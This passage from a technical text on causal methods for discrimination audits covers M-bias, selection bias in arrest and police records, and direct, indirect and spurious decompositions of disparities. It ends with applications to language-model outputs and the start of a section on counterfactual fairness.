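In 2007 Rubin published an article in *Statistics in Medicine* on designing observational studies to resemble randomized trials, with propensity scores as a main tool. Ian Shrier wrote to the journal to ask whether these methods could increase bias compared with a plain comparison of treated and untreated people. His example was the M-graph, named after its shape:

```
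treatment ← U1 → Z ← U2 → outcome
```

U1 and U2 are unmeasured, and Z is a measured variable that precedes the treatment. The referral example has this structure if the name is the treatment, gender is U1, experience is Z and the referral is U2.

Pearl (2008) answered yes to Shrier's question in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*. In the M-graph, the unadjusted comparison is unbiased, and adjusting for Z introduces bias. Using a propensity score does not prevent this, because in a very large sample it gives the same answer as adjusting directly for the same covariates. It can balance the measured covariates within each stratum while leaving unmeasured ones badly unbalanced.

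Rubin disagreed. According to Pearl's *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (2009), Rubin dismissed letters from Shrier, Arvid Sjölander and Pearl, and called avoiding conditioning on some observed covariates "nonscientific ad hockery". Pearl was Rubin's opponent in the dispute, but the three arguments he reports can be judged on their merits.

Rubin gave gender as an example of a variable that it would be silly to leave out of most studies. Pearl replied that the example proves little, because gender is rarely an effect of other variables in a study and so cannot be the collider in an M-graph.

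Rubin also thought the problem was rare, comparing it to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its tip", because he believed the plain comparison would be free of bias only if several imbalances happened to cancel out. Pearl answered that the absence of bias follows from the missing arrows, whatever the numbers are. Two fair coins, for example, are independent without any such coincidence, even if a bell rings whenever they match. He conceded that a pure M-graph may be rare, but argued that larger graphs often contain the same pattern. His seat-belt example, described earlier, came from Rubin's work on litigation against US tobacco companies, where seat-belt use was the first covariate listed.

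Rubin argued that Bayesian statistics requires conditioning on everything observed. Pearl pointed out that Bayesians also follow the old rule against adjusting for variables on the path from treatment to outcome. He argued that they should use everything they know, including what they know about causes, and that this knowledge can be a reason not to adjust.

The discussion moved to a blog in July 2009, when Gelman set out the points at issue in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*. A few days later, in *Rubinism* (2009), he separated Rubin's potential-outcomes model from Rubin's approach to Bayesian data analysis, and agreed with Pearl that the model does not require conditioning on all information. In *Resolution is Fast Approaching* (2009), Pearl welcomed Gelman's conclusion that "Conditioning depends on how the model is set up". Pearl soon declared the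 matter resolved, saying he had heard no objection.

Ten years later, *A Bayesian Solution to the M-Bias Problem* (Rohde, 2019) showed that a Bayesian model can include experience without causing the error if it also represents the unrecorded referral and how that referral relates to experience. The error comes from comparing men and women with equal experience and interpreting the difference as an effect of gender.

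Pearl was right about the mathematics, as the table of referrals shows, but it is less clear how much this matters in practice. The referral example uses very strong relationships, and the simulations that Gorbach and colleagues cite usually found only a small bias of this kind. An auditor who drops covariates to avoid colliders may bias her estimate more by leaving out something the screener rewards. If a covariate could be either a collider or something the screener rewards, she should report the estimate with and without it and say which graph would justify each.

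### Records that begin after an earlier decision

An office's records can also introduce a collider into an analysis. A prosecutor's files cover only people the police arrested, and the police may have arrested Black and white people on different grounds. Gaebler and colleagues worked out when an auditor can still use such files to measure discrimination in charging.

Their design has two stages. A police officer perceives a person's race and decides whether to make an arrest (M = 1). A prosecutor then reads the file, perceives the person as Black or white (Z = b or Z = w), and decides whether to press charges (Y = 1). Y(z, 1) is the charging decision that an arrested person would receive if the prosecutor perceived their race as z. The estimand is the second-stage effect:

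E[Y(b, 1) − Y(w, 1) | M = 1]

An auditor can imagine an experiment that changes the recorded race from "white" to "Black" in arrest reports before the prosecutor sees them. The arrest and the rest of the file are already fixed by then, so the auditor may restrict the analysis to arrested people and adjust for the file's other contents.

A structural analyst can write the same effect with do(Z = b) and do(Z = w) if the graph has separate nodes for race as perceived by the officer and by the prosecutor. If a single node for race affects both decisions, intervening on it also changes who is arrested. Do-interventions alone then cannot express the effect among the people the police actually arrested, although potential outcomes still can.

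Two assumptions make the second-stage effect identifiable from the prosecutor's files. Gaebler and colleagues call the first subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same covariates X, the race that the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the potential charging decisions:

Y(z, 1) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The assumption fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the auditor never sees, and such statements are more common in white people's cases.

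The other assumption is overlap between Black and white arrestees, which the auditor can check in the data. If the police arrested only Black people for some offense, she can leave that offense out, but her estimate then applies only to the remaining cases.

Under these assumptions the second-stage effect equals

Σ over x of { E[Y | Z = b, X = x, M = 1] − E[Y | Z = w, X = x, M = 1] } × P(X = x | M = 1)

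This is the adjustment formula from the invented company example, restricted to people who passed the first stage. It weights each stratum of people with identical covariates by its share of all arrests. When there are too many covariates to form exact strata, analysts usually fit a regression instead.

The total effect of perceived race across both stages is a different quantity, E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))], where M(b) and M(w) are the arrest decisions the person would receive if the officer perceived them as Black or as white. It includes cases in which a Black man was charged but would not have been arrested, and so not charged, had the police thought him white. Which effects count as second-stage depends on which stage the auditor treats as the first. If she starts with the stop, the combined effect of perceived race on arrest and charging among stopped people becomes a second-stage effect.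 Arrest files still aren't enough to estimate it, because they omit everyone whom the police stopped and let go.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which both the arrests and the charges were discriminatory. Officers could also write harsher reports about Black people. The prosecutor saw only race, criminal history and the officer's report, not the behavior that led to the arrest. The researchers generated 10,000 data sets for each of 25 combinations of bias in arrests and in charging.

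When the analysis included both criminal history and the report, it recovered the true effect on charging, no matter how biased the arrests were. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the truth 94 to 96 per cent of the time. When the analysis left out the report, it always underestimated discrimination, and the intervals contained the truth in at most 30 per cent of the data sets. In the simulation, Black people were less likely than white people to have been seen in a drug deal. Without the reports, the weaker evidence against Black arrestees hid part of the prosecutor's bias against them.

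### Charging decisions in one US county

Gaebler and colleagues then applied the method to felony arrests made between 2013 and 2019 in a large US county. They mention about 20,000 arrests in their introduction, but their analysis of race covers 25,918, of which 14,686 involved Black people and 11,232 non-Hispanic white people. The files did not distinguish Hispanic from other white people, so they inferred who was Hispanic from surnames. The analysis of gender covers 34,871 arrests. The covariates included the alleged offenses, criminal history, the place and time of the incident, and whether there was a weapon or body-camera footage. The estimated propensity scores overlapped well for both race and gender.

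| Comparison | Charging rates before adjustment | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points | −1.8 to 0.2 |
| Men minus women | 51% and 45% | 2.5 points | 1.4 to 3.7 |

The interval for race includes zero, and the interval for gender does not.

The files lacked some of what the prosecutors knew, including forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably does not hold exactly. The researchers asked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be, compared with the recorded covariates, to change the sign of each estimate. Such a factor would have to help predict both the charging decision and the arrested person's race or gender, beyond what the recorded covariates predict.

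An unrecorded factor as strong as criminal history or the presence of a weapon could not change the sign of either estimate. One as strong as the alleged offenses, or as the district where the incident took place, could easily change the sign for race and was close to the threshold for gender. In the most extreme case, an unrecorded factor as strong as all the covariates except the alleged offenses could raise the estimated effect of race to more than 13 points.

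The researchers' conclusion that both effects are limited is reasonable if nothing missing from the files mattered nearly as much as the alleged offense. Forensic evidence might matter that much to a prosecutor, but to undermine the conclusion it would also have to differ considerably between Black and white arrestees whose recorded cases look alike. The race estimate is so close to zero that a change of sign is a weak test of the conclusion. A move from −0.8 to +0.8 points would hardly alter it, so the possible size of the effect is more informative.

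The result is also of little use for assessing the burden of prosecution. Prosecutors brought charges in 748 of 1,637 arrests for drug possession, at nearly identical rates for Black and white people. Yet 62 per cent of those charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population. Estimating the second-stage effect would not resolve a disparate impact complaint, which would concern that figure and the policy of prosecuting drug possession.

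### The objection from biased selection

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) respond to an earlier draft of the charging paper. They study police officers who stop people and may then use force, and argue that subset ignorability would hold in this setting only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Principal strata are groups of encounters defined by what the officer would do if the civilian were white and what the officer would do if the civilian belonged to a minority. Officers would stop anyone in some encounters, such as an assault, but only a minority civilian in others, such as jaywalking. Stops of minority civilians are then a mixture of assaults and jaywalking, while stops of white civilians are nearly all assaults.

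Suppose that police encounter 100 minority civilians and 100 white civilians, and that half of each group are involved in an assault and half are jaywalking. Officers stop all the minority civilians but only the white civilians involved in assaults. In assault cases, they use force against 50 per cent of minority civilians and 40 per cent of white civilians. They use force against 20 per cent of minority jaywalkers, and would use it against 10 per cent of white jaywalkers if they stopped them. The stop records show force against 35 of 100 minority civilians (35 per cent) and 20 of 50 white civilians (40 per cent). The recorded rate is five points lower for minority civilians, although officers are ten points more likely to use force against them in either kind of encounter.

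If the records listed the offense, the auditor could compare assaults with assaults and find the ten points. For jaywalking, there would be no white stops to compare, so overlap would fail. Knox and colleagues argue that the same problem remains within every recorded category, because an officer's suspicion affects both the stop and the use of force and seldom appears in the file. In the causal graph, the stop is a collider between race and suspicion, just as experience was between gender and referral. But here the auditor cannot leave the collider out, because the files contain only people the police stopped.

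Even if race were random at the start of each encounter, subset ignorability would require the mix of encounters in minority stops to have the same average potential for force as the mix in white stops. In one of their examples, two-sevenths of potential stops are assaults, four-sevenths are jaywalking, and one-seventh are encounters in which officers would stop only a white person. The assumption then holds only if the gap in force between assaults and the white-only stops is exactly double the gap between assaults and jaywalking. If race is not random at the start, the bias from selection must exactly offset the bias from omitted variables, and nothing in police work would make either condition hold.

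The second-stage effect is also odd here, because for the jaywalkers it depends on how much force an officer would use against a white person he would never have stopped.

### Which cases each side has right

Gaebler and colleagues answer that, for a prosecutor's decision, biases don't have to cancel by coincidence. Among arrested people, race and unrecorded behavior may well be associated, because the officer responded to both. But in their model, the prosecutor knows about that behavior only through the report. Once the auditor adjusts for the report, the association can no longer affect the comparison of charging rates, whatever the numerical values in the model. Pearl had made the same kind of argument to Rubin, that a bias can be absent because an arrow is missing from the causal diagram and not because several biases cancel.

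Knox and colleagues accept the mathematics. They write that the bias disappears if race does not affect the stop, or if the hidden factor does not affect either the stop or the later decision. But they object to assuming that either condition holds for the police. So the disagreement is mostly about whether anything unrecorded that influenced the first decision also affects the second in some way other than through the first.

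When an officer stops someone and then uses force, it almost certainly does, because the officer carries the same suspicion from one decision to the other. Knox and colleagues are right about these cases, and Gaebler and colleagues, who opposed them, moved toward their position. Gaebler and colleagues' early draft, as Knox and colleagues quote it, treated one decider and two deciders alike. In the version published in 2022, they say only that the framework may be applicable to a single decider, and they later call discrimination in officers' use of force challenging to measure.

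Gaebler and colleagues' argument holds when the second decision-maker works from a file that the auditor can also read. A prosecutor who telephones the arresting officer is an intermediate case, because the officer's suspicion may influence the charge without appearing in the file. Similarly, if a recruiter chooses which applicants to interview and then rates them, an impression from the first telephone call can affect both decisions. But if a different person rates anonymized work samples that the auditor also has, bias in choosing whom to invite need not distort the comparison of ratings.

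Gaebler and colleagues' reply is weaker where it argues that their opponents' conditions are not necessary. They constructed a model in which a hidden factor affects both arrest and charging, yet subset ignorability holds. It holds because the hidden factor that leads to charges is equally common among arrested Black and white people, and changing one of the arrest rates would make it unequal. The counterexample is logically valid, but it relies on the kind of coincidence that Knox and colleagues had described.

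Knox and colleagues propose reporting a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. This also requires assumptions, including that minority and white encounters are comparable at the outset once the auditor has adjusted for the recorded covariates. They do not insist that this last assumption is plausible, because they wanted to show that serious problems remain even if it is true.

### What a complete log adds

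An automated decision can resemble the simulated prosecutor's decisions more closely than a real prosecutor's can. Suppose a screener's output is Y = f(A, X, U), where A is the name, X is everything else the program reads and U is a random draw inside the program. If the log contains all of X, the potential outcomes of applications with the same X can differ only because of the random draw, which is independent of the name. Ignorability then follows from how the software works, and the vendor's engineers can confirm it. For a human recruiter, X would include tone of voice, a remark in the corridor and anything else the recruiter noticed, most of it unrecorded.

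This argument holds even if an earlier stage was biased. If a recruiter forwards women to the screener only if they are outstanding, the women in the log will be better qualified than the men, but the log also contains the qualifications that the screener read.

A log that looks complete can omit information the auditor needs. A program may fetch a credit record or test result when it scores an applicant, then store only the score. If a vendor replaces the model in June, just as the share of women applying rises, women will be more likely than men to be scored by the new model, so the auditor needs the model version as a covariate. If the program ranks applicants against each other, she also needs data on the whole pool. If a recruiter makes the final choice after seeing the ranking, the auditor can use the log to support a claim about the ranking but not about who got the job.

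A more complete X also makes overlap harder to achieve. When X is the full text of an application, almost every value is unique, so few women can be matched with a man whose application has the same text. The auditor can find plenty of matches if she summarizes the text in ten fields, such as years of experience and highest degree. But the screener used the full text, so she must again argue that nothing she left out both affected the score and differed between men and women. A regression on more fields reduces this problem but relies on the shape of the fitted equation where comparable applications are scarce. If she can get access to the program, submitting the same text under another name is a better option.

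Finally, even a perfect log covers only the program's step. If a promotion program uses only managers' appraisals, an auditor can use the log to clear the program but not the managers, as with the biased interviewer whose ratings decided who was hired.

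## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

A promotion program can treat men and women with equal appraisals alike and still promote fewer women, because managers marked the women down in their appraisals. To explain such a gap, an auditor has to work out how much of it comes through each route that connects sex with promotion. Analysts who use structural causal models have formulas for this that require no data beyond ordinary records, but the formulas rely on assumptions that many statisticians in Rubin's tradition reject.

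### The standard fairness model

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, sort the variables in a dataset into four groups: the protected attribute X, the outcome Y, the mediators W and the confounders Z. They call the resulting graph the standard fairness model.

```
X → Y          direct route
X → W → Y      indirect route
X ↔ Z → Y      spurious route
Z → W
```

The double-headed arrow means that X and Z are associated for some reason outside the graph, as sex and age are in a trade that few women entered twenty years ago.

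With this template, the auditor avoids much of the work that Imbens complained about. *Causal Fairness Analysis* applies it to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, the program rated non-white people high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Race is X, age and gender go into Z, and juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge go into W. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether juvenile offenses lead to later ones, because the arrows inside a group don't matter. But the auditor must assume that no unrecorded factor influences two of the groups, unless those two are X and Z. For W and Y, that assumption is safest when Y is a program's output and the log holds everything the program read.

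### Three effects that add up to the gap

Let X = 0 stand for women and X = 1 for men, and let the mediator be experience. W(0) is the experience an applicant would have as a woman. Y(1, W(0)) is the result the same applicant would get if the screener responded to her as a man but her experience stayed as it would be for a woman. Y(1) is short for Y(1, W(1)), in which everything is as it would be for a man. Zhang and Bareinboim define three effects, given here for women:

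- The direct effect is E[Y(1, W(0)) − Y(0) | X = 0]. Experience stays put and only the screener's response to sex changes.
- The indirect effect is E[Y(1, W(0)) − Y(1) | X = 0]. The screener responds to everyone as a man, and experience moves from its male value to its female one.
- The spurious effect is E[Y(1) | X = 0] − E[Y | X = 1]. Both groups now count as men in every respect, so any difference left over comes from Z.

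The observed gap, men minus women, equals the direct effect minus the indirect and spurious effects. Those two are subtracted only because they are measured from man to woman. The figures below reverse their signs, so the three parts add up to the gap.

Take a company where confounders play no role.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high experience | 40% | 60% |
| Shortlisted, high experience | 50% | 60% |
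| Shortlisted, low experience | 20% | 30% |
| Shortlisted overall | 32% | 48% |

The gap is 16 points. If the screener applied the men's rates to the women's experience, it would shortlist 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 per cent of the women. The direct effect is therefore 42 − 32 = 10 points, and the indirect effect is 48 − 42 = 6 points.

The same arithmetic works with confounders. Under the standard fairness model, Zhang and Bareinboim prove that all three parts follow from the records:

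```
direct   = Σ { E[Y|X=1,w,z] − E[Y|X=0,w,z] } × P(w|X=0,z) × P(z|X=0)
indirect = Σ E[Y|X=1,w,z] × { P(w|X=1,z) − P(w|X=0,z) } × P(z|X=0)
spurious = Σ E[Y|X=1,w,z] × P(w|X=1,z) × { P(z|X=1) − P(z|X=0) }
```

The sums run over all values of w and z. Each line changes the decision rule, the mediators or the confounders and holds the other two fixed.

An analyst who prefers potential outcomes can get the same 10 points without any of this. She defines the treatment as the sex that the screener reads from the name, assumes ignorability given experience, and compares men with women within each experience band. The difference is 10 points in each band, so the stratified estimate is 10 whether she weights the bands by the women's experience (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10) or by the whole pool's. De Lara's two analysts would report 16 and 10 for this company, but both would report 10 if asked for the direct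 effect.

The spurious part matters most when the other two are zero. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a company that hires only on the basis of education, in a society where education makes people less religious. Religious people are hired less often, but the total, direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring are all zero, so the whole gap is spurious. In Rubin's framework, the spurious part is a version of the term in braces that Holland separated algebraically from the effect of treatment.

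### Berkeley admissions and a pay gap

*Causal Fairness Analysis* turns these effects into a procedure, which Plečko and Bareinboim call the Fairness Cookbook. The auditor sorts the variables into the four groups and estimates the direct effect with a 95 per cent confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of disparate treatment. She then tests the indirect and spurious effects the same way, and these count as evidence of disparate impact unless business necessity justifies using the variables that carry them. These labels are looser than the legal terms, because a direct effect doesn't prove intent and a disparate impact claim has to name a practice.

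Plečko and Bareinboim's first example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. They give two models that could explain the gap. In both, 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science departments, and the rest apply to arts and humanities.

| | Admission depends on department | Admission depends on gender |
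|---|---|---|
| Admitted, sciences | 80% of men and of women | 24% of men, 10% of women |
| Admitted, arts and humanities | 10% of men and of women | 24% of men, 10% of women |
| Admitted overall | 59% of men, 45% of women | 24% of men, 10% of women |
| Direct effect | 0 | 14 points |
| Indirect effect | 0.2 × 70 = 14 points | 0 |

A court can't tell from the 14-point gap alone whether the university discriminated, but it can if it also sees the results by department, because in the first model men and women do equally well within each department.

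In the real figures, the direct and indirect effects depend on whose choices of department are held fixed. The counts long used in statistics courses cover Berkeley's six largest departments, which admitted 44.5 per cent of 2,691 men and 30.4 per cent of 1,835 women. With department as the only mediator and the women's choices held fixed, the direct effect is −0.1 percentage points and the indirect effect is 14.3. With the men's choices held fixed, the direct effect is −7.1 points, in favor of women, and the indirect effect is 21.3. Most of the difference between the two direct effects comes from one department, which admitted 82 per cent of its 108 female applicants but only 62 per cent of its 825 male applicants. Because far more men than women applied there, it has a large weight only when the men's choices are held fixed.

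Both answers are valid, because the split depends on which group's mediators the auditor holds fixed whenever the effect of sex varies with the mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim propose averaging the two versions, which here gives −3.6 and 17.8 points, but the average describes neither group. If women brought the complaint, the first pair answers their question. An auditor who prefers the average should report both pairs beside it.

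The procedure's other example uses 2018 US census data on government employees, among whom men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The confounders are age, race and nationality, and the mediators are family status, education and job information.

| Part of the pay gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

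These parts add up to $13,431, close to the gap. The printed formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781, so the table probably shows that effect with its sign already reversed. If so, differences in age, race and nationality slightly reduce the gap. The analyst in the example decides that the spurious part is not discriminatory and finds evidence of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The direct effect of $9,980 includes every path that does not run through the listed mediators, so a coarse description of people's jobs would inflate it.

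### What a business-necessity claim changes

In the 16-point example, suppose the employer shows that the job requires experience. The estimates stay the same, but the six indirect points now count as lawful, and the employer has to answer only for the ten direct ones. If it can't show this, it has to answer for all sixteen.

The procedure lets an employer claim necessity for W or Z only as a whole. In the census example, W includes both education and family status, so an employer that defends its use of education would also get family status excused, although few courts would accept that a man's marriage justifies a higher salary. An auditor should therefore split W before anyone argues about necessity.

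Even when an indirect effect is lawful, increasing it requires justification. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a hypothetical case in which a company lets an AI system set salaries, and men whose pay has fallen sue. The court forbids any direct effect of gender and accepts pay based on qualifications, but requires the indirect effect to stay the same size as under the old system. By that standard, a new screener that gave experience twice as much weight, raising the indirect effect from 6 points to 12, would need a new justification for the additional 6 points.

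Employers sometimes try to remove the whole gap. If the company cut every man's chance by 16 points, it would shortlist 44 per cent of experienced men and 14 per cent of other men, or 32 per cent of men overall, which matches the women's rate. The indirect effect would still be 6 points, and the direct effect would now be −6, since men would do worse than women with the same experience. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that in linear models with randomly drawn coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with no overall gap almost never has all three parts equal to zero.

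Whether the company may do this is a legal question. Zhang and Bareinboim borrow a phrase US courts use about affirmative action and suggest calling a preference "narrowly tailored" if it is no larger than the disparity that remains once direct discrimination is removed. Their definition would allow a preference of at most six points. It would also permit De Lara's scoring rule that exactly makes up for the experience women were denied. No court has adopted this definition, and judges also ask why the remaining disparity exists, which the definition leaves out.

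### Effects along a single path

Splitting W requires path-specific effects. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) describes such an effect as the difference in the outcome when a change in the attribute is passed along only one chosen path. In the paper's COMPAS example, race and age are protected and prior offenses are a business necessity, so the paths from race and age through prior offenses are allowed and the direct paths are not. Someone who thinks the police record Black people's offenses more readily than other people's would contest allowing the path from race through prior offenses.

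Age has no natural pair of values to compare. An auditor could compare 60 with 30, or 45 with 44, and get a different effect each time. Edström and colleagues instead multiply rates of change along each path. In De Lara's equations, where a man gains α years of experience and each year adds one point to the score, the path through experience contributes α × 1 and the direct path contributes β. An unlawful path passes their test if the product is zero everywhere. On a lawful path, each step in the predictor must match the corresponding step in the data. This method suits claims like the age claims against Workday better than a single comparison of people over and under 40, but it assumes smooth relationships, which a hard cut-off at 55 would violate.

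Yu and colleagues use path-specific effects to separate the influence of qualifications on résumé scores from that of proxies, but knowing the graph is not always enough for this. Suppose a screener shortlists only applicants who have high experience and also pass a skills test. The pass rate is 80 per cent among applicants with high experience and 40 per cent among the others. Sex matters only through experience, which is high for 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, so the shortlisting rates are again 32 per cent for women and 48 per cent for men. The employer can defend the test but not the separate demand for experience, so the auditor wants to measure the effect along sex → experience → shortlist, excluding the part that runs through the test.

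That effect requires an odd hypothetical in which experience takes its male value when the screener reads it and its female value when the applicant sits the test. The effect depends on how each applicant's two possible levels of experience pair up, and the records show only the 40 and the 60. Here are two pairings that fit those figures equally well.

| | Being a man never lowers experience | Experience always flips with sex |
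|---|---|---|
| High experience either way | 40% | 0% |
| High only as a man | 20% | 60% |
| High only as a woman | 0% | 40% |
| Low either way | 40% | 0% |
| Shortlisted in the hypothetical | 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 40% | 0.6 × 40 = 24% |
| Effect along the path | 40 − 32 = +8 points | 24 − 32 = −8 points |

So the same graph and the same data are compatible with an effect of either plus eight or minus eight points. Even an experiment that could assign people's sex wouldn't decide between them, since nobody has both levels of experience. In 2005, Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl showed that, in general, this ambiguity arises when one variable has to pass on its changed value along one route and its unchanged value along another. They called such a variable a "recanting witness".

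The second pairing is far-fetched, and an auditor who assumes that being a man never lowers anyone's experience gets +8. This assumption, called monotonicity, gives a single answer where the graph alone cannot, and Imbens says graphs do not naturally represent it.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives a condition that avoids the problem. Whenever the auditor permits a variable, she must also permit every direct cause of it that the attribute affects. Permitting the test alone breaks the condition because experience influences the test, while permitting experience satisfies it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the monotonicity example shows. It would also require the employer in the earlier training example to defend its training scheme before the route through skill could be excused.

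### Outcomes from two worlds

The objections from Rubin's side begin with the expression Y(1, W(0)), which gives sex two values at once. An experimenter who could assign sex would see W(0) in the people assigned to be women and outcomes under X = 1 in those assigned to be men, but never both in the same person.

To compute averages of Y(1, W(0)) from records, an analyst therefore needs a cross-world assumption, one that relates what would happen under two incompatible settings. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, state it openly in their proof:

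Y(1, w) ⊥ W(0) | Z

Among people with the same confounders, the result a person would get as a man with experience w must be unrelated to the experience that person would have had as a woman. Single-world intervention graphs avoid this kind of assumption.

Researchers who do mediation analysis with potential outcomes usually assume sequential ignorability, which Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto set out in 2010. This assumption first requires that, given the confounders, the attribute is independent of the potential mediators and outcomes. It also requires that, given the attribute and the confounders, the mediator is independent of the potential outcomes, including those under the other value of the attribute. Randomizing the attribute guarantees only the first requirement.

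Most hiring audits would fail on the second. The auditor who lacked the referral data would have reported a nonexistent direct effect of 5.7 points against men. Recording more variables doesn't always help. If sex affects who takes a career break, and breaks lower both experience and the score, the auditor can put breaks and experience into W and estimate the effect through both together. But the auditor can't isolate the effect through experience alone, because breaks are a recanting witness: they also affect the score by another path.

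Rubin went further in a 2004 article, calling direct and indirect effects generally ill-defined and more often deceptive than helpful. On his view, a potential outcome belongs to a treatment that somebody could apply, and "a man's treatment with the experience you would have had as a woman" is not obviously such a treatment. He preferred to compare people in principal strata, such as the applicants whose experience would be the same whichever sex they were. Any effect of sex on these applicants must bypass experience, so no hybrid outcome is needed. But nobody can tell who they are, and they make up 80 per cent of the pool in one of the pairings above and none of it in the other.

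Pearl has replied that the legal test for discrimination uses exactly this hybrid. He often cites *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), in which a federal appeals court said the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. The ruling shows that the question is meaningful to judges, but it doesn't make the cross-world assumption true.

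Robins and Richardson offered a better reply in 2010, which others later developed under the name of separable effects. In their smoking example, they treat the cigarette as a treatment with two parts, nicotine and everything else, and suppose that only nicotine affects blood pressure. The mixed outcome, that of a smoker whose blood pressure stayed at a nonsmoker's level, then becomes the outcome of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial of such cigarettes could therefore test the direct effect.

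In hiring, sex can be split the same way, into what the screener reads from the name and what families, schools and employers responded to over the applicant's career. For a woman, W(0) is the experience on her application, so Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome when someone submits that application under a man's name. The ten direct points in the example are then an effect of the name, which auditors can check with an experiment.

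The split works only if the name affects nothing except the decision and the career affects the decision only through the listed mediators. A women's college on the résumé breaks the second condition if the screener takes it as a sign of sex and W does not include it. In a courtroom, where the judge sees the defendant, it is hard to say what would correspond to the name. The reply also supports the direct effect much more than the indirect one. Nobody can assign a woman a man's career, so the six indirect points still depend on records and on the claim that Z accounts for every other difference between the men and the women. This is tolerable for an audit because the direct effect is usually the one that the company alone has to answer for.

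### Language models and automated reports

An ordinary screener replaces only the equation for the outcome, Y, in the standard fairness model. A language model that fills in missing facts or writes an applicant's profile also replaces the equation for the mediators, W, and one that generates people from scratch replaces every equation. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends the decomposition to these cases. He starts with survey data, lets the language model supply the outcome, then the mediators as well, then everything, and recomputes the direct, indirect and spurious effects at each stage. Comparing the stages shows which of the language model's assumptions about the world changed the disparity.

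He applied this to ten open-weight models and three US surveys, with 8,192 people from each. For example, a model received a person's race, sex and age and had to write a short story mentioning the person's education, income and whether they smoked marijuana every month. A second model turned the stories back into data. The table shows two of the largest reversals, in percentage points, for Black and Hispanic people compared with white people.

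| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly marijuana use, survey | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
| The same, Gemma 3 27B supplying mediators and outcome | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.4 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 3.2 |
| Diabetes, survey | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| The same, Qwen 3.5 27B supplying everything | −1.8 ± 1.6 | −6.3 ± 1.5 | −1.6 ± 3.3 |

In the survey, minority respondents used marijuana less than white respondents of the same age, sex, education and income, but in Gemma's stories minority characters used it more. Across the ten models, between 7 and 44 per cent of the effects that disadvantage the protected group in reality changed sign. Models from the same developer were no more alike than chance would predict, so a clean result for one version is weak evidence about another, though a comparison of ten models could easily miss a modest resemblance. A model that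 writes stereotyped stories might still score a complete application evenly, so an auditor would have to test the scoring separately.

Okanović and colleagues try to remove chosen effects from such output. Their system estimates the relationships in real population data, deletes the paths the user has ruled out, draws a person's attributes from the adjusted data and has the language model write them up. In one example, an analyst wants fictional job applicants without any direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but allows effects through education. When the researchers removed the direct, indirect and spurious effects, the interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons across four models. When they allowed effects through education in a synthetic population, a salary gap remained, as intended. The method does not make the language model itself fairer, because the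 attributes come from outside it. It suits synthetic test data but would not repair a model that judges real applicants.

Berarducci and colleagues automate the audit report with a program called FairMind. The user names the outcome, the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind computes the effects and passes only the results to a language model, which explains them in prose. This division of labor is sensible because when the researchers gave the language model 395 rows of raw data instead, it got the total effect wrong and misdescribed the mediator's role. Keeping the raw records away from the model also protects the people in them.

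However, the result depends on how the user classifies the variables. Berarducci and colleagues twice measure how much more likely women are than men to have a low income in the Adult dataset, a widely used extract of US census records.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
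| Gap | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Spurious effect | Small | 16.8 points |

The researchers read the second result as showing no substantial discrimination. That is hard to accept because the "relationship" column contains values such as husband and wife, which nearly determine a person's sex and leave hardly any men and women to compare within each value. FairMind adds an imaginary record to each empty cell, and its estimates for male wives come largely from these records. This smoothing probably also explains why the plain gap moved from 19 points to 17, although that gap cannot depend on which columns the user calls confounders. The first analysis is also flawed because it treats education as preceding gender, when gender may influence education.

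Sensitivity analysis addresses how far errors of this kind can shift a verdict. But a company could run FairMind on both versions and publish the one it preferred, and the language model that writes the report could not detect this. Any such report should list the confounders and mediators, with a reason for each, before giving any results.

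## Asking what would have happened to one person

Direct, indirect and spurious effects are averages over a group. The woman who complained about the invented company's screener has a narrower question: would the company have shortlisted her if she had been a man? Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned questions like hers into a requirement for automated decisions. A decision is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received it had the protected attribute, and everything the attribute affects, been different. Write T for the attribute, X for the other recorded features and Ŷ(t) for the decision under do(T = t). The requirement is then

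P(Ŷ(t′) = y | X = x, T = t) = P(Ŷ(t) = y | X = x, T = t)

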